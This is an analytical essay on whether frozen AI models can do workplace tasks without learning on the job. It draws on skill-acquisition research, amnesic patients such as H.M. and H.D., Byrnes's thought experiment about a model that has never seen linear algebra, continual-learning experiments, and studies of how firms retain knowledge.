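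In *Human Performance* (1967), the psychologists Paul Fitts and Michael Posner divided the learning of a skill into three stages. In the cognitive stage, learners work out what to do and often talk themselves through it, as a learner driver does with the mirror and the clutch. In the associative stage, they make fewer mistakes, and each step begins to lead to the next. By the autonomous stage, driving takes so little attention that drivers can hold a conversation, though they may struggle to explain what their feet are doing.

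John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a mechanism for this change in 1982. Suppose an insurance handbook tells staff to ask when a leak began, because the policy does not cover slow leaks. A new claims handler stores this as a fact, and has to recall it and work out how it applies to each claim. With repetition, the fact turns into a rule of action: if a claim is about a leak and gives no date, ask for the date. The handler then asks without recalling the handbook. Steps that regularly follow one another also merge into one. Anderson called this process knowledge compilation, after the programs that translate readable code into a form a computer can run directly. The handler then learns from results, relying more on the rules that work and finding out where they don't apply.

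On this account, a frozen model stays a beginner with the company's own rules, although its large context window makes this less of a handicap than it would be for a person. Storing steps as tested code comes close to what Anderson meant by compilation, but practice does not tune the model's rules.

### The power law of practice

Practice makes people faster in a fairly regular way. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom brought together results from tasks as varied as reading inverted text and rolling cigars, and found that one formula fitted most of them:

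T = aN^(-b)

T is the time the Nth attempt takes, a is the time for the first attempt, and b reflects how quickly the learner improves. If a handler's first claim takes 60 minutes and b is 0.3, the tenth takes 60 × 10^(-0.3), or about 30 minutes, and the hundredth takes about 15. Every tenfold increase in experience halves the time, so the handler never stops improving but soon improves very slowly.

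This "law" may partly result from averaging. Evans, Brown and colleagues explain in *Refining the Law of Practice* that the early studies averaged over participants, while an exponential curve describes most individuals better. On such a curve, each attempt removes a constant share of the time the learner can still save. If quick learners level off early and slow ones keep improving, their average has a long tail that looks like a power law even though nobody in the group follows one.

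The table compares the handler above with one whose time per claim falls exponentially towards a minimum of seven and a half minutes, closing 2% of the remaining gap with each claim.

| Claim number | Power law | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 100 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 1,000 | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 10,000 | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |

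Neither curve allows for a slow start or a sudden improvement, such as when someone finds a better method. In most of the kinds of task they examined, Evans and colleagues found the best support for a delayed exponential, in which the speed-up starts slowly.

The choice of curve affects how long an employer keeps gaining from a worker's experience. On an exponential curve, a handler who has settled several hundred claims will get little faster, whereas under a power law a veteran keeps improving. Both curves describe speed, so they offer little evidence that AI must learn on the job. A model that settles a claim in two minutes on its first day is already faster than the veteran. If speed were all that people gained from practice, a frozen model could do without it.

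### What experts see in a problem

Practice also changes what people notice. In a study William Chase and Herbert Simon published in 1973, a chess master, a good club player and a beginner each looked at positions from real games for five seconds and then set up the pieces from memory. After one look, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the others, although later experiments with more players found that stronger players had a small advantage even then.

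Chase and Simon attributed the master's advantage to familiar patterns rather than simply a better memory. They proposed that a master sees groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembers each group as one item, which they called a chunk. They estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of these patterns. A player may be able to describe any one of them, but nobody learns to see them at a glance by reading a list.

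Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser found a similar difference in physics in 1981. They asked eight doctoral students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook problems into groups. The undergraduates, who had taken one course in mechanics, tended to group problems by the objects in them, such as springs or sloping planes. The doctoral students grouped them by the principle that solves them, so a spring problem and a sloping-plane problem could go together if both required conservation of energy. The undergraduates had been taught these principles in their course but did not yet recognize them in the problems.

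A system that relies on looking things up must be able to tell what kind of case it is handling, or even a well-organised handbook won't help. The claims agent that filed its lesson about a dishonest builder under "storms" had sorted the case as a novice would.

But a current model would very probably sort the physics problems as the doctoral students did, because it learned physics in training. It would lack only the patterns specific to one workplace, such as how a particular broker words a doubtful claim.

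### H.M. and J.C.

If documents could replace learning from experience, people who can no longer form new conscious memories should be able to manage with documents. The best known is H.M., an American with epilepsy. In 1953 a surgeon treated it by removing parts of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. His seizures became much rarer, but from then on he forgot nearly everything that happened to him, often within minutes.

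Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968), in *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*, describe his life 14 years later. His intelligence was above average and he understood jokes that depended on a double meaning, but in hospital he rang for the night nurse to ask where he was. "Every day is alone in itself," he said. On weekdays he went to a rehabilitation centre, where one of his tasks was mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard for display. After six months he could not describe the job, the place or the way there.

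H.M. could still learn some things. In Brenda Milner's first test, he drew a line between the two outlines of a star while seeing the star and his hand only in a mirror, which makes the pencil seem to go the wrong way. Over three days he became faster and made fewer errors, although he did not remember doing it before. In *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease* (1993), Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues later compared amnesic patients with healthy people. The patients learned the skill equally well and could apply it to a different pattern, and H.M. kept it for a year.

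This slow learning extended beyond manual skills. H.M. drew an accurate floor plan of the bungalow he had moved into after the operation and lived in for eight years. Nobody had taught him the plan, and he had presumably learned it by walking from room to room thousands of times. But in later tests he could not learn to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs, although psychologists had long thought that people with amnesia could. Working out a sequence of moves seems to need some of the conscious memory that he had lost.

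H.M.'s case does not test how well external memory works, because he does not seem to have used any. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia II* reports that other patients kept diaries, but that there is no evidence that H.M. made or used written reminders. It suggests that he may have found his own notes hard to write and to understand later. A simpler reason may be that his parents, whom he lived with, did much of his remembering for him.

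The patient J.C. is much closer to Otto, the man with the notebook in Clark and Chalmers's thought experiment. He was a 20-year-old student when a blood vessel in his brain burst. His ability to repeat something he had just heard remained normal, but he scored zero on the same scale after a delay, according to *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning*. When he arrived for rehabilitation, staff reported that he could remember nothing from one minute to the next.

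J.C. built up a system of notes and timers that helped him live independently. Unlike a notebook, a timer does not depend on its owner remembering to look at it. *Coping with amnesia* (Wilson, J.C. and Hughes, 1997), which J.C. co-wrote, describes how the system developed, using notes that he, his aunt and his psychologist kept over ten years.

This is the strongest human evidence that external memory can make up for much of what a damaged memory can no longer do. But J.C. took years to develop the system, had help, and kept refining it. He was also an unusually successful patient, which is why his psychologist thought his history worth publishing. He still had whatever slow learning his injury had spared. If he was like H.M. in this respect, using the system could have become a habit, even if he did not remember acquiring it.

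### Training an amnesic patient for an office job

A company in Toronto provided a more direct test of paid work. One of its clerks, H.D., had become severely amnesic in 1980 after encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. The company had found her a simple job, but early in 1986 it was about to abolish that job and asked psychologists whether she could learn another. In *Acquisition of Domain-Specific Knowledge in Organic Amnesia*, Glisky and Schacter (1987) report how they trained her to enter data from cards on which customers recorded meter readings from rented copiers.

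The computer showed nine columns with coded headings, and the right entry was not always obvious. For example, "DOC #" meant the last six digits of what the card called the serial number. Glisky and Schacter taught H.D. the job using a method of vanishing cues. The computer showed her a sentence about the job with its last word missing, then added letters of the word until she got it. In later rounds it gave her fewer and fewer letters, until she needed none.

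Her first card took almost an hour, and the two psychologists seriously doubted whether to continue. After six sessions she could complete all the sentences without a hint. In the following months she practised on about 2,400 cards, and her time fell to around 14 seconds a card, compared with 10 to 15 seconds for the company's experienced clerks. The whole programme took 32 sessions. On the job, she got down to about 10 seconds, and by the fourth month she worked without help.

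A change in the job can also interrupt improvement from practice, as it did for her when the trainers added some new keyboard operations. Her time per card rose from about 33 seconds to 60, and she needed roughly 200 cards to get back down to 30.

H.D. could do the job but could hardly describe it. When a colleague asked her over lunch which department she was working in, she could say only that she did something on a computer.

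Glisky and Schacter then trained her for a full-time job that involved 11 types of document, including invoices, shipping tickets and credit notes (*Extending the Limits of Complex Learning in Organic Amnesia*, 1989). She had to learn more than 250 pieces of information, and many of the rules had exceptions. For example, a document with "invoice" printed at the top right could also be an order, a payment or a shipping ticket. This kind of training took hundreds of hours over several months.

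In her first week in the new job she entered 979 documents and made 60 errors. In the fifth she entered 1,671 and made 16, and her average time had halved to 24 seconds. Throughout these five weeks one of the experimenters sat with her, prompted her when she made a mistake and called a supervisor when neither of them knew what to do. They also gave her a tray for documents she could not handle. At first she needed reminding to use it, but after two or three weeks she used it unprompted. The company took her on full-time.

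It is less certain how flexible her knowledge was. In earlier experiments, Glisky and Schacter had found that amnesic patients did much worse when the wording or setting differed even slightly from the training, and they called such knowledge hyperspecific. They chose H.D.'s first job because it required no problem-solving, and they taught her every step explicitly because they assumed that she could not infer any. Even so, she was slower at first because the zero key was one place further along on the company's keyboard than on the laboratory's. *Acquisition and Transfer of Word Processing Skill by an Amnesic Patient* describes another of Glisky's patients, who learned to use a word processor on his own at home but could not produce what he knew when the cues changed.

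Yet in the second job H.D. applied the rules to documents she had never seen. She made few errors on the first 240 in the laboratory, though unfamiliar documents slowed her down at work. No healthy person went through the same training, so nobody can tell whether she slowed down more than others would have. The rigidity may also have come partly from how the psychologists taught. In the early 1990s, Butters and colleagues cited an experiment by Arthur Shimamura and Larry Squire in which amnesic patients coped with reworded sentences as well as healthy people did.

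H.D. learned the rules of her job through repetition, until she no longer needed the sentences that stated them. She was not working from documents, and at ten seconds a card she would have had no time to look anything up. In the argument about AI, her case corresponds to a model that learns a job through changes to its weights.

But her case also offers one of the better arguments for the other side. The rules for her second job took up 225 training sentences, perhaps ten pages. A current model could read them in a few seconds, keep them all in its context window and probably enter the documents correctly on its first day. H.D. needed months of repetition because of how her memory worked, not because the job required it.

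### How far a frozen model resembles these patients

Many people describe language models as amnesic. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* develops the comparison with anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories after an injury. The comparison is apt in several ways. Patients keep what they knew before the injury, as a model keeps what it learned in training. They can follow a conversation but later forget it, and the usual remedy for both is a written record.

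H.M. could adapt within a session, as a model does through in-context learning. In one test, he had to sort cards by colour, shape or number, working out which was right from the examiner's responses. Each time he mastered the rule, it changed without warning. He completed all six stages and made unusually few errors from sticking to an old rule, perhaps because he soon forgot it. Afterwards he did not know that he had changed his method. Milner and colleagues thought his amnesia had probably helped him. A fresh session can similarly help an AI agent when its notes would have kept it following an outdated rule.

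Comparing a frozen model with an amnesia patient is misleading because they lack different abilities. H.M. and H.D. had lost most of the ability to record facts and events quickly, but they could still learn slowly through repetition. A frozen model with a notes file is closer to the reverse. It can record a fact at once and use it flexibly in the next session, if it receives the note, but its weights don't change however many times it repeats a task. A patient with the same deficit would be as slow at mirror drawing on the third day as on the first, and would never learn the way around the house.

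All of these patients relied on slow learning, so their cases cannot show whether work is possible without it. J.C.'s case shows that notes and timers can replace a good part of the memory for facts and appointments, and AI agents can already keep such records. H.D.'s case shows how much a person can achieve through slow learning when conscious memory is badly damaged. However, her damage was less severe than H.M.'s, and Glisky and Schacter thought her remaining conscious memory had probably helped.

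Unlike the patients, a model can read fast enough to go through all its notes before every task, whereas J.C. could not have reread ten years of notes each morning. The model also starts with knowledge of far more fields than any employee. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that agents with such aids already keep track of a long piece of intellectual work far better than any person with amnesia could. That seems right for work like H.D.'s, where the rules fit on a few pages and a clerk can put the exceptions in a tray.

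It is less clear that notes are enough for work that depends on thousands of small observations that nobody would think of writing down. H.M. came to know his house through such observations, as chess masters come to know their positions. If a workplace has patterns that a model's training did not cover, the notes have to describe them, and the model has to be able to grasp a new concept from text.

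## Whether a model can learn a new field from text alone

An AI agent can use a note about a workplace only if it understands the note. It usually can, because even an unusual company rule combines familiar ideas such as discounts, deadlines and signatures. It is less clear whether a frozen model can learn a field whose basic concepts were missing from its training. People learn unfamiliar concepts whenever they take up a new subject. If a frozen model cannot, some work requires AI to update its weights, and the strong conclusion is false.

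### Linear algebra for a model that has never seen a matrix

In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed a thought experiment. Suppose developers remove linear algebra from a model's training text, along with everything that builds on it. Linear algebra is the mathematics of vectors and matrices, which are lists and tables of numbers. The developers then freeze the model and put some linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes asked whether the model could answer hard questions that the books do not answer directly, and develop the field further. He strongly predicted that it could not.

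He reasons from how the concepts depend on one another. An eigenvector, for example, is a vector that a matrix turns into a multiple of itself. To understand this, a reader has to know what a matrix is and how it multiplies a vector. Nearly every sentence in the textbook connects such concepts, so a reader who knows none of them can't understand the book.

A language model writes one token at a time, and to choose each token it passes the text through a fixed stack of layers, perhaps a hundred in a large model. Each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. If working out each new concept from the previous one took 20 layers, a chain of five new concepts would use up a hundred-layer stack and leave no layers for solving the problem. A model that had learned linear algebra in training would not face this limit, because its weights would let it recognise a matrix within the first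 few layers.

Byrnes thinks it doesn't help for the model to write notes as it works, because the notes only add text to the context window and don't change the model's weights. The model might write down the advice to think of a matrix as a transformation, for example, but the textbook probably already contains that advice. If the model couldn't understand it there, it won't understand it in its own notes.

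A human student fills a notepad too, but over several weeks her brain also changes. Because of that change, she can follow her own notes and understand sentences in the fifth week that meant nothing to her in the first. Byrnes imagines her sending the notepad back in time to herself before the course. It would not save her much work, since she would still need weeks to learn the concepts. He expects the model to fail even with the working notes of Arthur Cayley, who developed the theory of matrices in the 19th century.

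This argument applies regardless of the context window's size. A longer window can hold more textbooks, but the model still has the same number of layers to process them.

As indirect evidence, Byrnes also pointed to the billions of dollars a year that AI companies spend on training data. He thinks this spending makes sense if models can use only concepts that appeared in their training data. But companies would have a reason to spend the money even if he were wrong, because a model with the knowledge in its weights does not have to reread large amounts of text for every question.

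### Replies to Byrnes

One reader objected that written reasoning removes the limit on steps. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens before answering goes through its layers 1,000 times in a row, which gives it 100,000 successive steps. Each token carries a result from the last layer back to the first. Models that reason before they answer already use this to solve problems they could not solve in one pass.

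Each token carries very little information, however. A model choosing among 100,000 possible tokens can pass on at most about 17 bits with each choice, while its internal results for a single token consist of thousands of numbers. The reader agreed that this was a bottleneck but thought models might manage with it. They clearly do manage when they apply concepts they already know, as in a long calculation, but Byrnes doubts whether they can form new concepts this way.

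The same reader pointed out that a model stores its intermediate results for every token and uses them when it processes later tokens. The reader argued that changing these stored results affects the next token in much the same way as changing the weights. If the model writes a good explanation of matrices, the results stored by the end of the explanation could represent the new concept in a form the model can use.

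Byrnes replied that the order of the layers still limits this. If a 100-layer model needs 60 layers to work out a concept, later tokens can use the result only above the 60th layer, which leaves 40 layers to build on it. The reader answered that a model might learn to write explanations so well suited to itself that its lowest layers could interpret them. It could write several and look for another whenever one failed. Reinforcement learning might train this ability, though the reader thought current models were bad at it.

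The two disagree about whether any text could explain eigenvectors to such a model quickly enough. Neither had an experiment to settle it, and nobody knows how many layers a new concept takes. The number presumably depends on what else the model knows. A model without linear algebra would still know arithmetic, functions and geometry, and a good teacher would start from those.

The limit also comes from how current models are built, so a frozen model with a different design might not have it in this form. Another reader suggested feeding the last layer's output for the previous token into the first layer. The weights would then act as a fixed rule for learning, and the changing activations would hold what the model had learned. Byrnes accepts that a system of this general kind could learn in principle, but doubts that anyone could train or run one in practice.

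Most work may need few wholly new concepts, and this is the reply that matters most for the economy. The first reader doubted that automating AI research would require learning anything as deep as linear algebra, because statistics and machine learning already have well-developed concepts and many easy improvements remain. Byrnes nearly agrees about ordinary programming. He thinks someone who had read billions of lines of code could do a typical eight-hour programming task just by recombining what they already knew. He also warns readers not to conclude that language models are stupid or can never lead to superintelligence.

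If Byrnes is right, the strong conclusion is wrong, but much of the weak one may still hold. The main exception he mentions is a company's private software, which has many interdependent parts that appear nowhere on the internet. He thinks models are more likely to fail there, and many large firms depend on such software.

### A theorem about combining concepts

Byrnes did not quantify his prediction. Xu and colleagues distinguish an agent's memos from changes to its weights, and they proved a theorem about how many examples a frozen model would need to store.

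Suppose a field has k basic concepts and the work consists of combining them in pairs. In insurance, the concepts might be policy clauses: one covers storm damage, another excludes houses that have stood empty for two months, and the claims handler has to know how the two interact. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 possible pairs. Suppose also that the agent has stored the correct answers for n of these pairs and always gets those right.

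The theorem rests on an assumption about the other pairs. Xu and colleagues assume that the frozen model answers at most a fixed share of them correctly, which they write as ᾱ, however well it reasons from the examples it retrieves. They expect this to hold where training contained little about how the concepts combine, as with one company's legal conventions. The agent's accuracy over all pairs is then at most

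n/N + (1 − n/N)ᾱ

To reach a target accuracy A, it must therefore store at least

n = N × (A − ᾱ)/(1 − ᾱ)

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If in-context accuracy is capped at 60% and the target is 90%, the agent needs to store at least three-quarters of them (0.3/0.4), or 3,713 pairs. With 200 concepts it would need to store 14,925, because doubling the concepts roughly quadruples the pairs.

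A model that updates its weights can need far fewer examples if it learns the rule behind the pairs. Xu and colleagues estimate the number to be on the order of (d log(1/δ) + log(1/β))/δ, where d measures how complex the possible rules are, δ is the error rate the company will accept, and β is the risk of missing that target. The number of pairs does not appear in the formula, so new concepts need not add much training if the rule stays equally simple. The formula leaves out a constant, so it does not give a specific number of examples to compare with 3,713.

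The requirement for the frozen model shrinks as its in-context accuracy improves, and disappears once that accuracy reaches the target:

| In-context accuracy on new pairs | Stored pairs needed for 90% overall |
|---|---|
| 30% | 4,243 |
| 60% | 3,713 |
| 80% | 2,475 |
| 85% | 1,650 |
| 89% | 450 |
| 90% or more | None |

A better model, or a note that states the general rule, could therefore make most of the stored examples unnecessary. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and say developers should measure in-context accuracy in each field before drawing conclusions from the theorem.

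The theorem is weaker evidence against frozen models than it may appear, because its conclusion depends mostly on an assumption that limits what the frozen model can infer. The other half of the theorem assumes that training can find the rule. If the answers follow no rule, training cannot predict the missing pairs either. The two kinds of system differ only where training can pick up a rule that the model cannot infer from examples in its context window. How often that happens is an empirical question, which Byrnes's thought experiment also raises.

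The calculation also treats every pair as equally common. In a real claims department, a few pairs come up every day and most rarely do. With the same 60% cap, the agent reaches 90% if its stored pairs cover three-quarters of incoming claims, so 200 stored answers are enough if 200 common pairs make up that share.

The experiments that Xu and colleagues cite have mixed results. Mosbach and colleagues found in 2023 that models handled unfamiliar material about equally well whether they had trained on a few examples or read them in context. Yao and colleagues found in 2026 that agents did better with lessons in their weights than with lessons in an external store, especially on new types of question.

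### Models with a field missing from their training

When Byrnes proposed his experiment, he noted that nobody had carried it out. Researchers have since tried similar ones on small models.

Li, Zeller and colleagues (*LittleLearner*, 2026) trained a five-billion-parameter model only on text suitable for American elementary schools, where pupils are at most about 11. They filtered out concepts from later grades and trained a second model of the same size on unfiltered text for comparison. When they asked the first model about Schrödinger's cat, it described a cat with two faces.

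They then tried to teach the frozen model later mathematics through its context window. For each type of problem, they supplied three examples with handwritten solutions. The examples helped slightly with elementary problems and not at all with later ones. Written explanations did not help with either.

This looks like the failure Byrnes predicted, but updating the model's weights did not work much better. Li, Zeller and colleagues also trained the model further, including with reinforcement learning on problems from all grades. Its results on later mathematics improved only modestly, and no more than when the reinforcement learning used elementary problems alone. The model may have been too weak to learn the material either way. In-context learning tends to be weaker in small models, as the researchers acknowledge, and three examples provide much less material than a textbook.

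A model called Talkie had slightly more success. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained this 13-billion-parameter model only on texts from before 1931, so it had read nothing about digital computers. After seeing examples of Python code in its context window, it could write simple working programs. According to AI Beat (2026), these were one-line programs or small modifications of the examples.

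So a frozen model can learn something from a field that did not exist when its training texts were written. But writing a one-line program does not require a long chain of new concepts, and modifying an example may require hardly any. Talkie's result is therefore weak evidence on whether a model that starts with matrices could go on to learn eigenvectors.

There is some evidence that such chains matter when a model learns by updating its weights. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports on models trained on new documents together with extra material. Material on the prerequisites helped the models draw inferences more than background on the topic did, though the background helped more with facts. This fits the first step of Byrnes's argument, but it does not rule out that a frozen model could learn the prerequisites from its context.

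What a model already knows can also greatly reduce the data it needs to learn a missing skill. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models on game records that included replies to check, an attack on the king, but gave the models no training signal from those replies. When they restored the signal, the models reached a set level of skill with less than 1% of the data that a new model needed, or 3.1% to 7.5% counting a warm-up phase that used other moves.

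How quickly the models learned depended on the rule. Marosi and Antal also tried an artificial rule that scrambled the correct replies. A new model found the two rules about equally easy, but the experienced chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the artificial one. The real rule was easier for them because it fitted what they already knew about chess. They also needed less data as their general play improved. A seven-billion-parameter model relearned the programming language Rust in a similar way, after the researchers had removed nearly all of it from the training text.

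These models learned by changing their weights, so they do not show what a frozen model could do. The results suggest that Byrnes's model might need less teaching than a beginner, since it would already know a lot of related mathematics. They also suggest that periodic retraining might take fewer resources, at least for a small gap in a familiar field. Li, Zeller and colleagues left a much larger gap, which may be why further training helped their model so little.

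None of these experiments gave a leading model a whole textbook on a field that was new to it. Leading models use their context much better than the models tested, so these results don't settle the prediction about linear algebra.

### Learning that builds on earlier learning

The researcher Andrew Lampinen thinks the hard part of continual learning is building on what has already been learned. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), he argues that researchers spent too long on catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases earlier learning. Large models with broad training forget much less than the small networks in early experiments. Companies already train them in several stages on very different material, which would not work if each stage erased the one before.

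Lampinen thinks models are weakest at cumulative learning. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better afterwards. A language model can often learn a new task in context, but there is no general method for carrying what it learned into later work. Writing notes, retrieving documents and training on its own summaries all help, but a model cannot fit unlimited notes into its context or train on every session.

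He thinks combining these methods may be enough, in which case the main obstacles are cost and engineering, but that developers may instead have to remove the sharp boundary between a model's context and its weights. Brains have no such boundary, since their connections change over periods ranging from milliseconds to a lifetime.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the July 2026 comparison of eight methods, used monthly changes in Wikipedia as well as tests on finance, biology and email. On the Wikipedia test, rewriting the prompt worked best for learning the changed facts, scoring 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. That score fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15, with one method that updates the weights while training the model to stay close to its earlier self. Reinforcement learning best balanced learning the changed facts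 with retaining the unchanged ones. Updating the weights therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn new facts without losing others that are still true.

Training the weights had a greater advantage over changing the prompt in a test on company reports. The model had to predict whether a firm's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after its annual report. Each report contains only a faint clue, so the model had to find patterns across many reports. The researchers trained it on each year from 2015 to 2020 in turn. The training method that kept the model close to its earlier version eventually got about 62% of predictions right for later years, compared with about 50% before training. The two prompt-based methods got worse at predicting later years, and one of them had filled its prompt with general advice about financial analysis.

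This resembles the tacit knowledge of an experienced worker. But the 62% comes from near the end of the series, when few later years were left for testing. Reinforcement learning, which also changes the weights, did badly because the feedback was too noisy. All these results again come from one small model, and the patterns in share prices are extremely faint. The tests covered new facts and new regularities in familiar fields, so they do not directly address Byrnes's question about new concepts.

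### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Lampinen adds that a model might reach new insights even if it learns a new field less efficiently than a mathematician does. A later result in mathematics tests this idea. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about the zeros of a function closely connected with prime numbers. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof also covers a broader version. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

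*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, also lists an OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid dynamics in September and hundreds of solutions to other open problems in October.

In March, Byrnes had cited mathematicians' view that language models had not come up with useful new concepts. The Riemann proof alone does not refute him, because Claude had learned number theory in training, whereas the model he imagines has never seen the field it is supposed to develop. The proof counts against him only if it depends on important new concepts that Claude formed and used without any change to its weights.

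Nobody can yet say whether the proof contains such concepts. It consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. McBurnett reports that Lean's community certified it within a day, but no human has read it through. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The proof may contain a powerful new idea, or it may combine known methods on a scale that no person could manage.

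Mathematicians may learn whether Claude found a new concept as they simplify its proof. Terence Tao argued in 2026 that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first to a proof and more on digesting proofs, which includes finding the right proof of a result. If they can reduce Claude's proof to a few hundred pages built around a new definition, that will be good evidence that Claude found a new concept.

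De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof has to give people insight, and that these proofs do not. Their objection matters a great deal for mathematics as a human activity, but much less for what a model can do. Claude could have relied on a new concept that no human has recognised yet.

Even at ten tokens a line, the proof's 17 million lines come to 170 million tokens, far too many for Claude's context window. The later parts must therefore have relied on earlier results stored in files, in the weights or both. Files suit this work well, because a later step can cite an earlier theorem by name without repeating its proof.

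The finished proof is compatible with Anthropic having trained Claude on its partial results along the way, and also with Claude's weights having stayed fixed throughout. If Anthropic did train Claude this way, the proof supports learning in the weights, but if the weights stayed fixed, it is strong evidence that a frozen model with good files can build very long chains of new results.

Claude also had Lean, which rejects any faulty step in a proof at once. With such a checker, a model can try many approaches and keep only what is correct, even if it understands a new idea poorly at first. Few workers have anything similar, and a claims agent that misunderstands an unfamiliar clause gets no immediate warning. When an earlier AI system used the same kind of checker, Byrnes pointed out that human mathematicians had made progress for centuries without one.

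## How firms keep knowledge when workers leave, and how AI systems could

A claims department can replace nearly all of its staff over ten years and still settle claims in much the same way, so it seems to depend more on its documents and habits than on any one employee's memory. This is perhaps the most promising human evidence for the view that AI need not learn on the job.

### Where a firm's knowledge is

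In 1991 the management researchers James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson listed six places where an organisation keeps what it has learned. Several of them include documents, but documents are only part of what the list covers. The last column of the table adds the nearest equivalent for a group of AI agents.

| Place | In an insurance company | For AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | A handler remembers a dishonest builder | Notes, if an agent wrote them |
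| Culture | Staff share stories and shorthand | Instructions that every session loads |
| Procedures | The steps from a claim form to a payment | Skill files and code |
| Structure | Junior staff may approve payments up to a limit | Permissions in the harness |
| Layout of the workplace | Handlers overhear the fraud team | Shared folders and message channels |
| Archives outside the firm | Auditors and former staff remember old cases | The same |

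Some of these places keep a lesson in effect after everyone has forgotten the reason for it. For example, the limit on what junior staff may approve probably goes back to an expensive mistake, but it works just as well for people who never heard about it.

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that a firm keeps its knowledge mainly by carrying out its routines. Each member has to know their part of a routine and recognise the messages that call for it. Suppose a solicitor's letter arrives about a disputed claim. The post room sends it to the claim's handler, who stops writing to the customer directly, and the legal team expects the file that afternoon. Nobody needs to know the whole sequence, and it may not be written down.

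A firm can usually replace one person easily because the remaining staff teach the newcomer her part. If a new handler forgets to send a file, the legal team asks for it, and after two or three such requests she remembers. Losing half the department at once is much worse because too few people remain to teach the newcomers. A firm can also lose a routine that it stops using, even if the handbook survives.

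### A car plant and some textile mills

The best evidence that a firm can keep knowledge after workers leave comes from a car factory. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) used defect records for roughly 190,000 cars built at one assembly plant over about a year. The cars had many faults when production of new models began, but defects per car fell by about two-thirds in roughly the first two months.

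The plant started the year with one shift and added a second some weeks later. The second shift's defect rate soon matched the level that the first had taken weeks to reach. If the improvement had been in the heads of the first shift's workers, the second shift's defect rate should have started near the first's original level. Levitt and colleagues concluded that much of the learning had passed through the workers, but that they had not retained most of the knowledge themselves. They thought this was consistent with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity.

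For example, a worker might notice that a door seal keeps catching, and an engineer might then alter the tool that fits it. Anyone at that station then fits the seal correctly, including a new hire. This is close to the kind of case that would support the argument about AI, because the worker has to notice the problem but only has to remember it until somebody changes the tool. A frozen model can hold a problem in its context window for that long.

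But a car plant is unusually well suited to this. Each worker repeats a short task many times a day, inspectors find most faults quickly, and a change to the equipment applies to every later car. The new shift could also learn from supervisors and the first shift, and its workers presumably got better at their tasks in the first few weeks.

*Does Management Matter?* (2013), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports a trial of something closer to a company handbook. It took place at textile firms near Mumbai whose mills kept poor records and had large piles of unsorted stock. Consultants spent a month examining each of 20 plants. In 14 of them, chosen at random, they stayed another four months to help introduce 38 management practices, such as logging quality defects daily and maintaining the looms before they broke down. Productivity in those plants rose by 17% in the first year.

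Many of the practices were ways of recording information and acting on it, so the result supports the view that institutions can make the same workers more productive. It doesn't show that the practices could have replaced the weavers' skills, because experienced people still ran the looms.

When Bloom and colleagues returned nine years after the trial, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they still used many more than the plants that had received only the examination. Practices had also spread to other plants in the same firms. When the researchers asked why a practice had disappeared, one of the most common answers was that a manager had left. So a written procedure may still need somebody who cares whether people follow it. AI agents might have an advantage, because a harness can require the daily log for as long as the company wants it.

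### How fast firms forget

Other economists have tried to measure how quickly a firm's experience fades. The best-known case is the Liberty ship, a cargo ship that American yards built in the Second World War. The yards produced more than 2,700 of them to a nearly uniform design, so it is fairly easy to see whether a yard was improving.

The usual learning curve counts every ship a yard has ever built, so a ship from two years ago contributes as much experience as one from last month. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple dropped this assumption in 1990. They let each month's stock of experience lose a fixed share before the new ships were added:

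K(this month) = λ × K(last month) + new output

Here K is experience, measured in ships, and λ is the share that survives a month. At the lower end of the estimates, λ was about 0.75, a loss of 25% a month. At that rate, if a yard with 100 ships' worth of experience stops building, it has 75 ships' worth left after one month, 56 after two, and about 3 after a year (100 × 0.75^12).

That is hard to believe of shipbuilders who had not left, and the estimate has not held up well. Thompson (2007) rebuilt the data from records in the National Archives so he could control for changes in what the yards were building. This matters because a yard that switches to a different kind of ship will look less efficient for a while even if nobody has forgotten anything. He found far lower rates of forgetting, which "may well be zero".

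Some sources give Thompson's estimate as 3% to 6% a month. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, for example, quotes the researcher César Hidalgo giving this range and adding that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is correct at 6% a month, but at 3% it would take nearly two years.

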